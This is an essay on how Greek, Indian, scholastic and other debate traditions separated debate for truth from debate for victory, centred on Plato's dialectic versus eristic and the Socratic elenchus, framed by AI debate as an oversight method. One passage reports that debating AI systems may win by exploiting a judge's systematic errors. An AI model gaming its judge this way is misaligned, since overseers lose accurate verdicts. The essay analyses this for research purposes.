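# How classical traditions separated debate for truth from debate for victory, and what this means for debates between AI systems

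## What separates a debate aimed at truth from one aimed at winning?

A formal debate is an exchange of arguments under agreed rules about who speaks for which side, what each side may do, and how the debate ends. Philosophers use "argument" to mean a conclusion together with the premises someone offers to support it. Argumentation is the exchange of such reasons. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Argument and Argumentation* (2021), argumentation starts only when someone asks for support for a claim or the speaker sees that the claim needs it.

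People in ancient Athens, classical India, the monasteries of Tibet and the universities of medieval Europe all made debate an organised practice with roles and penalties. Many of them also noticed that the honours go to the winner, even though the winner may be wrong. They devoted much of their writing about debate to addressing this problem.

### The parts of a debate

Suppose Ana wants to cut down the old chestnut tree in the courtyard she shares with her neighbour Ben, who wants to keep it. They agree to argue their cases in front of the building's manager, who will decide.

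The thesis is the statement in dispute, here "the chestnut should come down". Ana is the proponent, who puts forward and defends the thesis, and Ben is the opponent, who attacks it. Some traditions call Ana's role the answerer, respondent or defender, and Ben's the questioner or challenger. The manager is the judge. Elsewhere the judge may be a teacher, a court or a crowd. Some debates have no separate judge, so the two parties have to recognise for themselves when one of them has lost.

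The burden of proof is the duty to give reasons for a claim or lose the point. Ana says the trunk is rotten, and Ben asks how she knows. If she has no evidence, she loses the point, even if the trunk really is rotten. The manager cannot see inside the tree but still has to decide, and the burden of proof determines who loses when nobody knows. Ana has the burden for the thesis as a whole because she is asking for a change. But each claim made along the way has its own burden, so if Ben replies that the roots are holding up the garden wall, he has to give the manager some evidence about the wall.

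How far the duty extends is disputed. Rhode (2017) distinguishes two positions. Under what he calls dialogical egalitarianism, a speaker must support or retract any assertion that someone questions. Under dialogical foundationalism, some propositions are privileged and need no support until someone gives a reason to think them false. Rhode rejects the existing arguments for both and asks instead which would better serve the goal of philosophical dialogue. Both can be abused. If every assertion is open to challenge, Ben can ask Ana how she knows that trees ever fall over, and keep asking such questions until the manager loses patience. If some assertions are privileged, Ana has an incentive to claim that hers are.

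A fallacy is an argument that looks good but isn't. Ben might say that Ana only wants more light on her balcony. Perhaps she does, but that has no bearing on whether the trunk is rotten. If the only evidence of rot were Ana's word that she saw it, her interest in the balcony would be fair to raise, because the manager would have to decide how far to trust her. Most fallacies have a reasonable counterpart like this, which is one explanation the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives for why they are hard to spot. Another is that the speaker may be trying to fool the audience rather than the other debater. Ben knows that Ana will see through his remark about the balcony, but he makes it to sway the manager.

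### Where the two aims meet and where they part

The case for letting people try to win is strong. Ben wants to keep his tree, so he will probably look harder for the weak spot in Ana's case than a neutral manager would. John Stuart Mill and Harriet Taylor Mill held that argument improves beliefs best when people really disagree, because an opponent forces each side to examine what it would otherwise take for granted. On this view, the two sides cooperate by opposing each other. Adversarial courts rest on much the same idea. Each party presents its strongest case, and comparing them should lead to a better judgment than either party's account alone. People also seem to be better at evaluating other people's arguments than at producing good ones themselves, a finding the encyclopedia credits to the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier, and a debate has each side evaluate the other's arguments.

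Economists have described a kind of debate that can aim at truth even if the debaters don't care about it, though the designer of the debate may have to. *Debates and Decisions* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2001) treats a debate as a way for an uninformed listener to get information from two informed people who hold opposite positions. The designer looks for the rules that give the listener the best chance of reaching the right conclusion.

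A debater who loves the truth can't ignore persuasion either. If Ana is right about the rot but the manager doesn't believe her, the tree stays up and could fall on someone.

Debating to win differs from debating for truth mostly because of the judge. Someone who wants to win will do whatever persuades the judge. If only good reasons persuaded the manager, Ana's best strategy would be to have good reasons, but real judges respond to other things as well. In typical experiments, people are fairly good at detecting faulty reasoning. They do worse outside the laboratory, especially when a bad argument favours what they already believe or concerns something they know little about. The second case is troubling because people mostly need debates for questions they can't already answer.

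The two aims can also conflict when the judge reasons correctly. Nickerson, in *Argumentation*, says that winning verbal disputes takes skill in building a case, which can mean collecting the evidence on one side while ignoring or discounting the rest. He contrasts this with supporting a conclusion through impartial reasoning. Suppose Ana has read that pruning would make the tree safe but doesn't mention it. The manager may reason perfectly from everything said in the courtyard and still get the answer wrong. Having Ben there helps only if he also knows about pruning.

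In AI debate, two AI systems argue against each other so that a weaker judge can decide more accurately. Designers of this method ask about the classical rules of debate because a system can win by exploiting the judge's systematic errors. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, think that debate training will probably lead systems to do this unless designers restrict the players. The problem is most acute in philosophy. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, count most philosophical issues among the questions that have no accessible ground truth and no widely accepted method of resolution, so nobody can check afterwards whether the judge was right.

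The Greeks used "eristic", from *eris* (quarrel), as an insult for argument that aims to win, or to seem to win, whatever the truth. Plato contrasted it with dialectic, which seeks truth through question and answer. The historian Theodor Gomperz remarked that "nobody ever called himself an Eristic". *Dialectic And Eristic* (2014) takes up his remark and argues that eristic should also be distinguished from antilogic, the practice of setting an opposed argument against any argument. A person can practise antilogic systematically, and even competitively, while keeping to the rules, as a boxer does. An eristic arguer will use anything that passes for argument and drop the rules once they get in the way. On this view, the fault in eristic is this readiness to break the rules, rather than the wish to win.

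The wish to win is common. Dale Hample and colleagues studied about two hundred American students in 2010 and concluded that arguing in its natural state is verbal force aimed at defeating the other person. That sample is too narrow to establish a fact about human nature, but Arthur Schopenhauer had reached a similar view in 1831. He thought people defend what they have said out of vanity, even when they suspect it is false. He also thought this obstinacy could be useful, because an argument that looks decisive may later turn out to have an answer, and the person who refuses to give in will still be looking for it. *Dialectic And Eristic* adds the example of criminal cases reopened because somebody would not accept apparently conclusive evidence of guilt. Requiring everyone to concede at the first good objection would make debates less bad-tempered, but some truths would be lost.

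### A simple model of the incentive to cheat

Simple arithmetic helps in comparing the rules that different traditions adopted. The payoffs below are invented for illustration, and no classical author reasoned this way.

Ana has a surveyor's report which says that one limb of the chestnut is dead. She considers telling the manager that "the surveyor found it dead" and letting him think of the whole tree. Call this a trick. It gains her g if nobody notices, it costs her c if somebody exposes it, and the chance of exposure is q. On average the trick brings in (1 − q)g and costs qc, so it pays when

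(1 − q)g > qc.

The reasoning comes from the economics of crime. Becker (1974) assumes in *Crime and Punishment* that a person commits an offence if its expected utility exceeds what they could get by using the same time and resources elsewhere. On this account, offenders differ from other people in their costs and benefits but need not differ in their basic motivation.

Let g = 1, c = 1 and q = 0.3. The left side is 0.7 and the right side is 0.3, so Ana gains 0.4 on average by using the trick. If only the penalty changes, it has to reach (1 − q)g/q, which is 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33, to remove that average gain. That is well over twice what she stands to gain from the trick.

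Besides changing the penalty, a tradition can raise the chance of exposure, for example by making the proponent answer one short question at a time, which leaves less room to slide from a limb to a tree. With the other numbers unchanged, q would have to reach 0.5. A tradition can also reduce the prize. A medieval master closed a disputation with his own reasoned verdict on the question, which made victory worth less to the debaters. Here g would have to fall to about 0.43. A third option is to choose or train debaters who dislike winning this way. We can represent that dislike as an amount subtracted from Ana's payoff whether or not anyone catches her, and in the example 0.4 is enough. The Indian lists of points of defeat, faults that lose the debate for whoever commits them, mainly affect the penalty, though publishing a list also lets everyone know what to watch for.

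In this small model, raising the chance of exposure deters tricks more than raising the penalty does, because exposure both brings the penalty and takes away the prize. Doubling the penalty to 2 still leaves the trick with an average gain of 0.1, whereas doubling the chance of exposure to 0.6 gives it an average loss of 0.2. Becker reports a similar generalisation, common among people with judicial experience, that the probability of conviction affects the number of offences more than the size of the punishment does. But if the tree has already been cut into firewood by the time Ben reads the report, Ana keeps her gain either way, and doubling the chance of exposure does exactly as much as doubling the penalty. A debate therefore needs some way to catch tricks before the verdict.

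The model also leaves out the effect of penalties on honest debaters. Judges sometimes mistake a sound but unfamiliar argument for a trick. Suppose the manager makes that mistake one time in ten, and that a sound argument also gains 1 when it succeeds. Under a penalty of 2.33, the argument is worth 0.9 − 0.233, or about 0.67, on average, so Ana will still make it. If he makes the mistake three times in ten, he penalizes sound arguments as often as tricks, so a penalty large enough to deter tricks also deters sound arguments. Heavy penalties are therefore safe only when the judge can tell the two apart. Penalties also don't stop a debater who is sincerely wrong, because she doesn't know she has anything to hide.

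### The traditions in time and place

These are the main periods and texts. The Greek, Latin and Islamic entries largely follow the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Argument and Argumentation*, and the Indian dates come from the same encyclopedia's *Logic in Classical Indian Philosophy* (2011). Many of the early dates are approximate.

| Tradition | Region | Period | Main texts or practice |
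|---|---|---|---|
| Greek dialectic | Athens | 5th–4th century BCE | Plato's dialogues; Aristotle's *Topics* and *Sophistical Refutations* |
| Chinese disputation (*biàn*) | China | 5th–3rd century BCE | The Mohist canons; Xúnzǐ |
| Indian debate theory | South Asia | 1st–6th century CE and later | *Caraka-saṃhitā*; *Nyāya-sūtra*; the Buddhists Vasubandhu and Dignāga |
| Rabbinic dispute | Palestine and Babylonia | 1st–6th century CE | The Mishnah and the Talmuds |
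| Islamic disputation theory | Baghdad, then the wider Islamic world | From about 900 | Theological and legal *jadal*; from the 14th century, *ādāb al-baḥth* |
| Scholastic disputation | Latin Europe | Chiefly 12th–15th century | University disputations; *obligationes* |
| Tibetan monastic debate | Tibet | From about the 12th century to the present | Debate as daily training in the monasteries |
| Formal dialogue theory | Europe, Australia and North America | From the mid-20th century | Charles Hamblin's *Fallacies* (1970) and later dialogue systems |

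Several of these traditions borrowed from one another. Scholars in Baghdad were reading Aristotle in Arabic by the ninth century, Latin scholastics built on Greek methods, and Tibetan monks inherited their logic from Indian Buddhists. A rule found in both Aristotle and a Paris lecture hall may therefore have been handed down. Borrowing is harder to argue for when the same rule appears in Athens and early China, so those cases are better evidence that people facing the same problem tend to arrive at the same rule.

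## How did Plato distinguish dialectic from eristic?

Plato (about 427–347 BCE) wrote nearly all his philosophy as conversations. The main speaker is usually his teacher Socrates, who left no writings and who argues mostly by asking short questions. Some of the sophists, paid teachers who travelled between the Greek cities, also argued this way, and many Athenians saw no difference between them and Socrates. Plato thought there was a large difference but never gave a single definition of it, so readers have to piece it together from remarks in several dialogues and from the *Euthydemus*, his long comic display of eristic.

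### Two arguments from the *Euthydemus*

Euthydemus and Dionysodorus are elderly brothers who used to teach fighting and courtroom speaking and recently took up argument. They say they can teach virtue. Socrates asks them to begin by persuading a boy named Cleinias to care about wisdom, and a crowd gathers to watch. Euthydemus asks Cleinias whether those who learn are the wise or the foolish. In the translation in *Plato in Twelve Volumes* (1924), Dionysodorus leans over to Socrates with a broad smile and whispers that "whichever way the lad answers, he will be confuted."

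Cleinias answers that the wise learn. Euthydemus gets him to agree to three more things:

1. While you were learning something, you did not yet know it.
2. While you did not know it, you were not wise.
3. Anyone who is not wise is foolish.

By this argument the foolish learn, and Cleinias gave the wrong answer. The brothers' followers cheer, and Dionysodorus immediately asks who learnt the piece when the writing master dictated it, the wise boys or the foolish ones. Cleinias says the wise ones and is told he is wrong again.

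Socrates explains the trick. The Greek verb *manthanein*, "to learn", can mean acquiring new knowledge or using knowledge one already has to understand something. Boys learn a poem they don't know in the first sense and "learn" a dictation, whose letters they already know, in the second, so the two results don't conflict. The word for "foolish", *amathēs*, also helps the trick because it can mean stupid or merely untaught, and a clever boy may well be untaught. Socrates compares the brothers to people who pull away a stool as somebody sits down. He says a person could master many such tricks and know no more about the subject than before.

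Later in the *Euthydemus* (1924 translation) Dionysodorus turns to Ctesippus, a young man who admires Cleinias and owns a dog with puppies:

1. This dog is a father.
2. This dog is yours.
3. So this dog is your father.

Does Ctesippus ever beat the dog? He does, he says, since he can't beat Dionysodorus. Then he beats his own father.

The argument has a form that usually works. If a dog is a spaniel and the dog is yours, it is your spaniel. The form fails with nouns that express a relation, because a father is always the father of somebody, and the first premise leaves out whom. Once we fill that in, the dog is the father of some puppies and belongs to Ctesippus, and nothing follows about who fathered Ctesippus. The gap is easy to miss because "yours" can mean either ownership or kinship. The historian George Grote, in *Plato, and the Other Companions of Sokrates*, finds the same ambiguity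 in the brothers' argument that Socrates may sell or sacrifice his gods because they are "his" just as his cattle are. Grote also warns against feeling superior to the victims. We notice the mistake in these arguments because we already know that the conclusions are absurd, and we can easily miss the same mistake when the conclusion is plausible.

The brothers follow strict rules. Francisco Villar (2016), in *Los megáricos como sofistas erísticos*, identifies four features of their practice. They ask questions but avoid answering any, try to refute whatever the other person says, rely on ambiguity, and confine him to "yes", "no" or one of the alternatives they offer. If he adds a qualification or asks what the question means, they accuse him of dodging. When Socrates and Ctesippus manage to question them, they claim to know everything, including cobbling and the number of the stars, because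 admitting ignorance of anything would contradict what they have said. The rule against qualifications makes their tricks work, which complicates the idea that an eristic is someone who drops the rules when they get in the way.

### What a dialectician does instead

In Plato's *Meno* (1924 translation), Socrates defines figure, meaning shape, as the one thing that always accompanies colour. Meno objects that somebody might not know what colour is. Socrates says that his answer was true, and that to an eristic questioner he would add only, "if it is wrong, your business is to examine and refute it." With a friend he would give a more dialectical answer, one that is true and uses only what the other person admits he knows. So he checks that Meno understands the words "limit" and "solid", and then defines figure as the limit of a solid. Meno can test this definition for himself, unlike the first.

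The *Theaetetus* contains a similar standard for questioners, though Plato has a sophist give it. Socrates imagines how Protagoras, by then dead, would complain about the way Socrates has treated him. In the translation that *Dialectic And Eristic* quotes, the mere disputer "may trip up his opponent as often as he likes", while the dialectician is in earnest. The dialectician corrects the other person only when necessary, and points out errors that come from that person himself or from the company he has kept. Protagoras argues that people whom a questioner treats fairly will blame themselves for their confusion and turn to philosophy, while those he trips up will blame him and grow up hating philosophy.

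In *The Republic*, Plato attributes some eristic to an honest mistake. Socrates says that many people fall into it against their will, thinking they are reasoning when they are only disputing, because they "cannot define and divide". His example is an objection to his proposal that women as well as men serve as a city's guardians. Socrates has already agreed that people with different natures should do different work, so an opponent may say that he contradicts himself, since women and men differ in nature. Socrates replies that bald men and long-haired men also differ in nature, yet nobody infers that if the bald ones make shoes, the others must not. Before applying the principle, we have to divide differences into kinds and ask which kind matters for the work. The opponent has not done this and has found only a contradiction between words.

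In Plato's *Gorgias* (1925 translation), Socrates describes the right attitude to losing an argument. He says that people who disagree often suspect each other of spite and end up trading abuse, so he will go on questioning Gorgias, a famous teacher of rhetoric, only if Gorgias shares his attitude. Socrates is glad to refute a falsehood and just as glad when somebody refutes one of his own. He considers being refuted the greater benefit. He argues that a false belief about the matters they are discussing is the worst evil a person can suffer, and that it is better to escape it oneself than to free somebody else from it.

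That argument works only for sound refutations. Cleinias had no reason to be glad when the brothers refuted him, and they could easily fool a person who welcomed every refutation. Gorgias says he has the right attitude but worries that the audience may be tired. When the audience asks for more, he agrees to continue because it would be shameful to back out after offering to answer anyone. His concern for his reputation keeps the inquiry going, at least for a while.

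Plato also worried about what eristic does to people over time. In book 7 of the *Republic*, Socrates keeps the city's future rulers away from dialectic until they are thirty. Young people who get a taste of argument, he says, are "like puppy dogs" that love to pull and tear at anyone who comes near. After refuting many people and being refuted by many, they soon believe nothing that they believed before. Socrates compares such a youth to an adopted boy who discovers that the people who raised him are not his parents. He stops respecting them, cannot find his real parents, and starts listening to flatterers. In the same way, a questioner can take away a young man's inherited beliefs about justice without giving him better ones. Even a fair refutation can do this harm at the wrong age, because the young man may be unable to defend his beliefs.

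In the *Phaedo*, Socrates calls the end of this process misology, the hatred of argument, and compares it to misanthropy. People become misanthropes when they trust others without knowing much about them, are let down several times, and decide that nobody is honest. Similarly, people who trust arguments without any skill in judging them see several collapse and decide that no argument is sound. Socrates thinks that people who spend their time on opposed arguments run this risk most of all, and that they mistake their distrust for wisdom when they should blame their own lack of skill. He admits that he is in danger too, because he is about to die and would like the soul to be immortal, so he may be arguing like a man who wants to win. The difference, he says, is that he mainly wants to convince himself. He knows that he could still be deceiving himself, so he tells his friends to oppose him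 with every argument they have if they think he is wrong.

### Socrates turns down an umpire

In Plato's *Protagoras* (1924 translation), Socrates and Protagoras quarrel about how to conduct their debate. Protagoras gives a long answer about how the same thing can be good for one creature and bad for another, and the company applauds. Socrates says that he is forgetful and asks for shorter answers. Protagoras asks who will decide how short they should be. He says he has fought many contests of speech and would not have become famous in Greece if he had argued in whatever way his opponents demanded. Socrates gets up to leave, and their host Callias grabs his cloak to stop him.

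Several guests then try to save the discussion. Alcibiades sides with Socrates and says that Socrates is only joking about being forgetful. Prodicus, a specialist in fine distinctions between words, asks the two men to dispute, as friends do, instead of wrangling, as enemies do. Hippias suggests that they compromise on the length of speeches and choose an umpire to monitor it, and the group likes the idea.

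Socrates rejects the idea of an umpire with an argument by cases. If the umpire is their inferior, he should not be overseeing his betters. If he is their equal, he will do just what they would do, and they don't need him. If they look for a superior, they will find nobody wiser than Protagoras, and pretending otherwise would insult him. Socrates proposes instead that Protagoras ask questions for as long as he likes while Socrates shows how a person ought to answer, and that they then change places. They need no single supervisor, because "you will all supervise it together."

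Socrates' argument is a weak reply to Hippias, who wanted somebody to limit the length of speeches, which doesn't require being wiser than the speakers. It has more force against an umpire who would decide which of them is right, though even then a person may be able to weigh arguments that he could not have invented. Socrates also accepts as supervisors the same people who applauded Protagoras' long answer. His proposal to exchange roles is better, since each man has to answer under the rules that he imposes as questioner. The brothers in the *Euthydemus* work hard to avoid answering under their own rules. Still, short answers suit Socrates, and Protagoras agrees to them very unwillingly.

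### A name for other people

Plato may have coined the words "dialectic" and "eristic". In 1990 Edward Schiappa searched the *Thesaurus Linguae Graecae*, an electronic collection of Greek texts, and concluded that the Greek terms for "rhetoric", "dialectic", "antilogic" and "eristic" first appear in Plato. *Dialectic And Eristic*, which reports the search, adds that "eristic" and its relatives occur only about a dozen times in Plato. Because so much fifth-century prose is lost, the search cannot show that nobody used these words earlier. But it does make it risky to assume that "eristic" named a recognised profession before Plato wrote.

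The accusation seems to be older than the *Euthydemus*. In about 390 BCE Isocrates, who ran a rival school in Athens, attacked people who waste their time on disputes while pretending to look for truth. Villar argues that he meant the pupils of Socrates in general, including Plato. On this reading, Plato used the *Euthydemus*, which Villar dates to around 384, to pass the charge on to another group of Socratics, the Megarians, who followed Euclides of Megara. An ancient biographer reports that people called this group first Megarians, then eristics, and later dialecticians. Its members were known for argumentative questions, and some enforced the same yes-or-no rule as the brothers. One of them, Alexinus, asked the philosopher Menedemus whether he had stopped beating his father and would not accept the reply that he had never started.

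If Villar is right, Plato left out the Megarians' best defence. According to Villar, they believed that language expresses reality poorly because it is full of ambiguities. This belief would give them a serious reason to derive absurdities from ordinary words, and the double refutation of Cleinias would count as evidence for it.

The identification is far from certain. *Father of the Dogs?* instead examines whether the brothers represent the Cynics. Chance (1992), in *Plato's Euthydemus*, sees no need to identify them with any school, because "eristic" was already a term of abuse that anyone could use, and Isocrates had used it against Plato. Grote thinks Plato invented both the brothers and the mild Socrates who opposes them, and that no class of professionals ever made a living from arguments that everybody could see were false.

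### Does the distinction survive?

More damagingly, Grote claims that nobody can draw a distinct line between the sophist and the dialectician. Everyone uses bad arguments sometimes, he says, and their opponents think they do it constantly. He considers Socrates more eristic than Protagoras, because Protagoras preferred to lecture while Socrates spent years seeking out people to refute. Many of the young men Socrates questioned felt so humiliated that they never came back, according to his pupil Xenophon. Grote remarks that in the *Euthydemus* Plato shows a less combative Socrates, "with his claws drawn in".

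Plato's Socrates also uses arguments that look no better than the brothers'. He gets Protagoras to accept that each thing has only one opposite and that folly is the opposite of both wisdom and temperance, and he concludes that wisdom and temperance are the same. But "folly" may mean ignorance when opposed to wisdom and lack of self-control when opposed to temperance. Even while showing the brothers how to treat Cleinias properly, Socrates argues that wisdom is good fortune. He says that wise pilots, generals and doctors do better than ignorant ones, so a wise person needs no luck. Cleinias is surprised but agrees, although the argument confuses success with luck, since even a skilled pilot can meet a freak storm.

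Plato may have seen that Socrates resembled the sophists. In the *Sophist*, a visitor from Elea offers several definitions of the sophist. The fifth is a person who argues for money, in private and by short questions and answers, about justice and other general matters. Without the money, that is a fair description of Socrates. The sixth describes people who question someone who wrongly thinks he knows something and show him that his opinions conflict. He then becomes angry with himself and gentler towards others. The visitor compares these questioners to doctors who clear out the body before feeding it. He hesitates to call them sophists, warns that a wolf also looks like a dog, and settles on sophistry of a "noble" kind. Many readers recognise Socrates in this sixth definition.

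Defenders of the distinction can first point out that Socrates wants the truth, while the brothers want applause. Grote answers that a purpose does not change an art, just as medicine is the same whether or not the doctor charges. He is right that good intentions cannot repair a bad argument, but they do affect what a questioner does next. When Socrates sees Cleinias trapped by an ambiguity, he explains it, while the brothers look for another one.

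A second reply appeals to care for the other person. Grote agrees that Socrates gives Cleinias the encouragement and guidance a modest boy needs, while the brothers only confuse and humiliate him. But care doesn't guarantee truth, and Cleinias accepts the bad argument about luck partly because Socrates is kind to him.

Method gives the best reply, because other people can observe it. Socrates demands short answers too, but he lets the answerer settle what the words mean. When Protagoras says that he calls some things good although they don't profit human beings, Socrates asks whether he means things that profit no human being or things that profit nothing at all. The brothers forbid that kind of clarification, and Dionysodorus's whisper shows the result. If they can refute Cleinias whichever answer he gives, then

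P(refutation | his answer is true) = P(refutation | his answer is false) = 1,

and the refutation is no evidence at all about who learns. The same test applies to Socrates. He refutes nearly everyone he questions, so his refutations tell us something only if a true and consistent set of beliefs would have survived them.

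## Can Socratic refutation establish a truth, or only expose inconsistency?

Even when Socrates argues fairly, he seems to prove less than he says he does. Scholars call his kind of refutation the elenchus, from a Greek word for refuting. He uses other things a person accepts to derive the denial of that person's claim. In "The Socratic Elenchus" (1983), Gregory Vlastos set out the form of these arguments and asked how they could prove anything. The article has shaped most later work in English on Socrates' method, according to Wolfsdorf's survey *Socratic philosophizing* (2012).

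### The form of the argument

On Vlastos's account, a standard elenchus goes like this:

1. The answerer asserts a thesis, p, which Socrates thinks is false.
2. The answerer grants some further premises, q and r.
3. Socrates argues, and the answerer agrees, that q and r entail not-p.
4. Socrates concludes that p is false.

For example, Charmides, a young man in the dialogue named after him, says that sound-mindedness is restraint. He grants that sound-mindedness is always a fine thing and that restraint sometimes isn't, so sound-mindedness can't be restraint.

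The last step doesn't follow. If q and r entail not-p, then p and r entail not-q, and p and q entail not-r. Charmides has learnt only that his three statements can't all be true. He could keep his definition and say instead that restraint is always fine, or that sound-mindedness sometimes isn't. Socrates hasn't argued for either premise, so he has given no reason to reject the definition rather than one of them. Vlastos called this "the problem of the elenchus".

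Socrates' demand for sincerity makes the problem harder, because the answerer has to believe both his thesis and the premises. Richard Robinson, whom Schmidt (2025) quotes in *Travelers in Truth*, described the art of the elenchus as finding premises that the answerer believes and that entail the contrary of his thesis. Requiring sincerity keeps people from defending positions they don't care about. But it also means that Charmides believes his thesis p as well as the premises q and r, so we can't tell from his belief alone which of them is false.

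### Socrates against Polus

The most important example is in the *Gorgias*. Polus, a younger admirer of Gorgias, thinks that suffering wrong is worse than doing it. Socrates says that Polus really believes the opposite, and so does everyone else. He won't take a vote on the matter, because the only witness he needs is the man he is arguing with. Plato has Polus answer that suffering wrong is worse, but that doing wrong is more shameful ("fouler" in the 1925 translation). The rest of the argument uses that concession:

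1. Fine things, such as beautiful bodies, colours, music and laws, are fine because they give pleasure, or bring benefit, or both.
2. Shameful things are therefore shameful because of pain or badness, and the more shameful of two things must exceed the other in pain, in badness or in both.
3. Doing wrong is more shameful than suffering it.
4. So doing wrong exceeds suffering wrong in pain, in badness or in both.
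5. People who do wrong are not in more pain than people who suffer it.
6. So doing wrong exceeds suffering it in badness, which means that it is worse.

Polus accepts each step. When Socrates asks whether anyone would choose the worse and more shameful thing, Plato has Polus reply that nobody would, "by this argument at least". Socrates then says he had been telling the truth.

Critics have mostly attacked the comparison of pain in step 5. In 1967 Vlastos asked to whom wrongdoing is supposed to be painful, an objection that *Did Vlastos Refute the Refutation of Polus?* (2005) sets out step by step. Socrates won Polus's agreement to step 1 with examples of things that please those who see or hear them. By the same standard, a shameful act should be painful to see, hear about or contemplate. But step 5 compares the wrongdoer's pain with the victim's. If a man cheats his orphaned nephew out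 of an inheritance and grows rich, onlookers may find the uncle's success more painful to think about than the nephew's poverty. Polus could then say that doing wrong is more shameful than suffering it because it pains onlookers more, and nothing would follow about which of the two is worse.

The argument about Ctesippus's dog has a similar gap. "Father" needs an "of whom", just as "painful" needs a "to whom" and "worse" needs a "for whom". Wrongdoing might be more shameful because it does more harm to the city, and a selfish man could accept that and still prefer doing wrong to suffering it.

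Vlastos thought that Plato had missed the flaw in Socrates' argument against Polus. *The Refutation of Polus in Plato's Gorgias Revisited* (2016) calls the argument incomplete rather than fallacious, because one of its main premises gets the support it needs only later, in the conversation with Callicles and the closing myth. Michelle Carpenter and Ronald Polansky think the fallacy is deliberate. On their reading, Plato saw the flaw and had Socrates argue unfairly, so that Socrates illustrates his own subject by doing Polus an injustice.

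In the dialogue, Callicles withdraws a premise on Polus's behalf. He says that Polus was ashamed to speak his mind, and that doing wrong is more shameful only by convention, not by nature. Roberts shows in *Callicles’ Critique & the Argumentative Structure of Plato’s Gorgias* that if steps 1 and 2 are about what is shameful by nature, step 4 no longer follows. Roberts doubts that Polus had this distinction in mind, but Callicles certainly does. Socrates replies that the many are stronger than any one man, so if the stronger are better by nature, as Callicles holds, then nature supports the common opinion too. Callicles answers that by "stronger" he never meant a rabble of slaves. Roberts thinks Socrates' reply fails, and that Socrates spends much of the remaining conversation attacking the view of the good life behind Callicles' objection.

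Much later, Socrates says that "bonds of iron and adamant" hold his conclusions in place. He then adds that he doesn't know how these things are, only that he has never met anyone who could deny them without looking ridiculous. The two remarks are consistent if Socrates is claiming an unbroken record rather than a proof. But by then Callicles has admitted that he is agreeing to get the argument over with, and has then refused to continue, leaving Socrates to answer his own questions.

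### Vlastos's two assumptions

Vlastos wanted to explain how Socrates could think he had proved something. He suggested that Socrates relied on two assumptions:

- **A.** Anyone who has a false moral belief also has true beliefs that entail its denial.
- **B.** Socrates' own moral beliefs are consistent with one another.

Suppose Socrates had a false moral belief. By A, he would also have true beliefs that contradict it, so his beliefs would be inconsistent, which B rules out. All his moral beliefs must therefore be true. He believes the premises he offers to Polus, so they are true and Polus's thesis is false.

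Plato never has Socrates argue for A. Vlastos thought that Socrates relied on experience, since whenever someone held a moral view that Socrates thought false, he could find other beliefs of theirs that contradicted it. If Polus had taken back his concession about shame, Socrates would have started again from a different premise. Richard Kraut replied that nobody could seriously expect to do this forever, because Socrates has a limited number of arguments.

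Thomas Brickhouse and Nicholas Smith raised a more serious objection. An elenchus shows that a person's beliefs conflict but not which of them are true. Socrates can count Polus as evidence for assumption A only if he already knows that Polus's thesis is false and that the premises Polus grants are true, which is what A was supposed to help him show. A also implies that nobody with a false moral belief can be fully consistent. Callicles wants to be consistent, and refuting Polus doesn't show that he can't be.

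There is better evidence for B, the assumption that Socrates's beliefs are consistent. In the *Gorgias* he says that philosophy always says the same things and that he follows her. If many conversations have exposed no contradiction in his beliefs, that is also some evidence that there is none. But a person can repeat two incompatible claims for years. Kraut also believes Socrates when Socrates says that moral questions perplex him, and infers that his beliefs are not wholly consistent.

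Checking all of a person's moral beliefs for consistency would also take a long time. Someone with a hundred moral beliefs has 161,700 sets of three, and a contradiction may appear only when all three beliefs in a set are considered together. At ten sets a day, checking them would take about 44 years. Socrates also usually asks the questions, so he tests other people's beliefs more than his own, although he tests his own to some extent whenever he uses them as premises.

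Even if A and B are both true, Socrates' moral beliefs could still be false, because, as Brickhouse and Smith noticed, the true beliefs mentioned in A need not all be moral ones. Suppose Socrates believes that every just man is happy and that Aristides was just, but also believes, correctly, that Aristides was miserable. The first two beliefs are consistent with each other, and the third contradicts them. B doesn't rule this out, because it covers only his moral beliefs and the third isn't one. It would rule this out if it covered every belief he might use in an argument, but Brickhouse and Smith found no good evidence in Plato that Socrates claimed so much.

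Wolfsdorf reports that in the same year Vlastos conceded to Kraut that only the *Gorgias* contains evidence for A. Vlastos now said that in the earlier dialogues Socrates simply chooses premises so reasonable, and so firmly fixed in the other person's thinking, that he sees no serious risk of the person taking them back.

### What else could Socrates have proved?

Hugh Benson accepts that the elenchus shows only inconsistency and argues that this is all Socrates needs. On his view, Socrates' immediate aim is to test whether people know what they claim to know. Knowing about courage requires at least consistent beliefs about it. If a general contradicts himself about courage, he lacks the knowledge he claims, and Socrates can establish this without knowing what courage is.

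This makes the logic defensible, but it fits some of the dialogues badly. After refuting Polus in the *Gorgias*, Socrates asks whether he hasn't proved that what he said was true. Alejandro Santana finds the same attitude in the *Crito*, the *Euthyphro* and the first book of the *Republic*, where Socrates expects people to give up their thesis and accept his conclusion. Benson answers that the *Gorgias* is untypical, and that Socrates may have reached his firm moral views through other kinds of argument. He also admits that it is hard to see how Socrates could gain knowledge by exposing other people's ignorance.

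Other scholars think the premises can be credible in their own right. Kraut points out that every argument must start from something unargued, so if this were a defect, nobody could prove anything. Polansky thinks Socrates starts from accepted opinions, as Aristotle would later require of dialectical arguments. Santana observes that Socrates and the answerer both accept the premises, but only the answerer accepts the thesis. Their agreement gives each of them more reason to accept the premises, just as two people who separately recognise a distant figure as Jones each have more reason to think it is Jones.

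A little probability theory helps in assessing these views. If q and r entail not-p, then

P(not-p) ≥ P(q) + P(r) − 1.

If two premises are each 95 per cent likely to be true, the thesis is at least 90 per cent likely to be false. Few arguments about ethics do better. This minimum falls as premises become more numerous or more doubtful. The argument against Polus depends on three main premises: the account of what makes things shameful, the claim that doing wrong is more shameful, and the comparison of pain. If each is 80 per cent likely, we can conclude only that Polus is at least 40 per cent likely to be wrong. If he had good reasons for his thesis before the conversation, those reasons also count against the premises.

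Kraut is right that the elenchus can support a conclusion, but only as strongly as its premises allow. Santana's point about agreement adds less than it seems to, because Polus's agreement with Socrates is not independent evidence in the way that two people separately recognising Jones would be. Polus accepts the account of shamefulness because Socrates has just led him through a series of examples.

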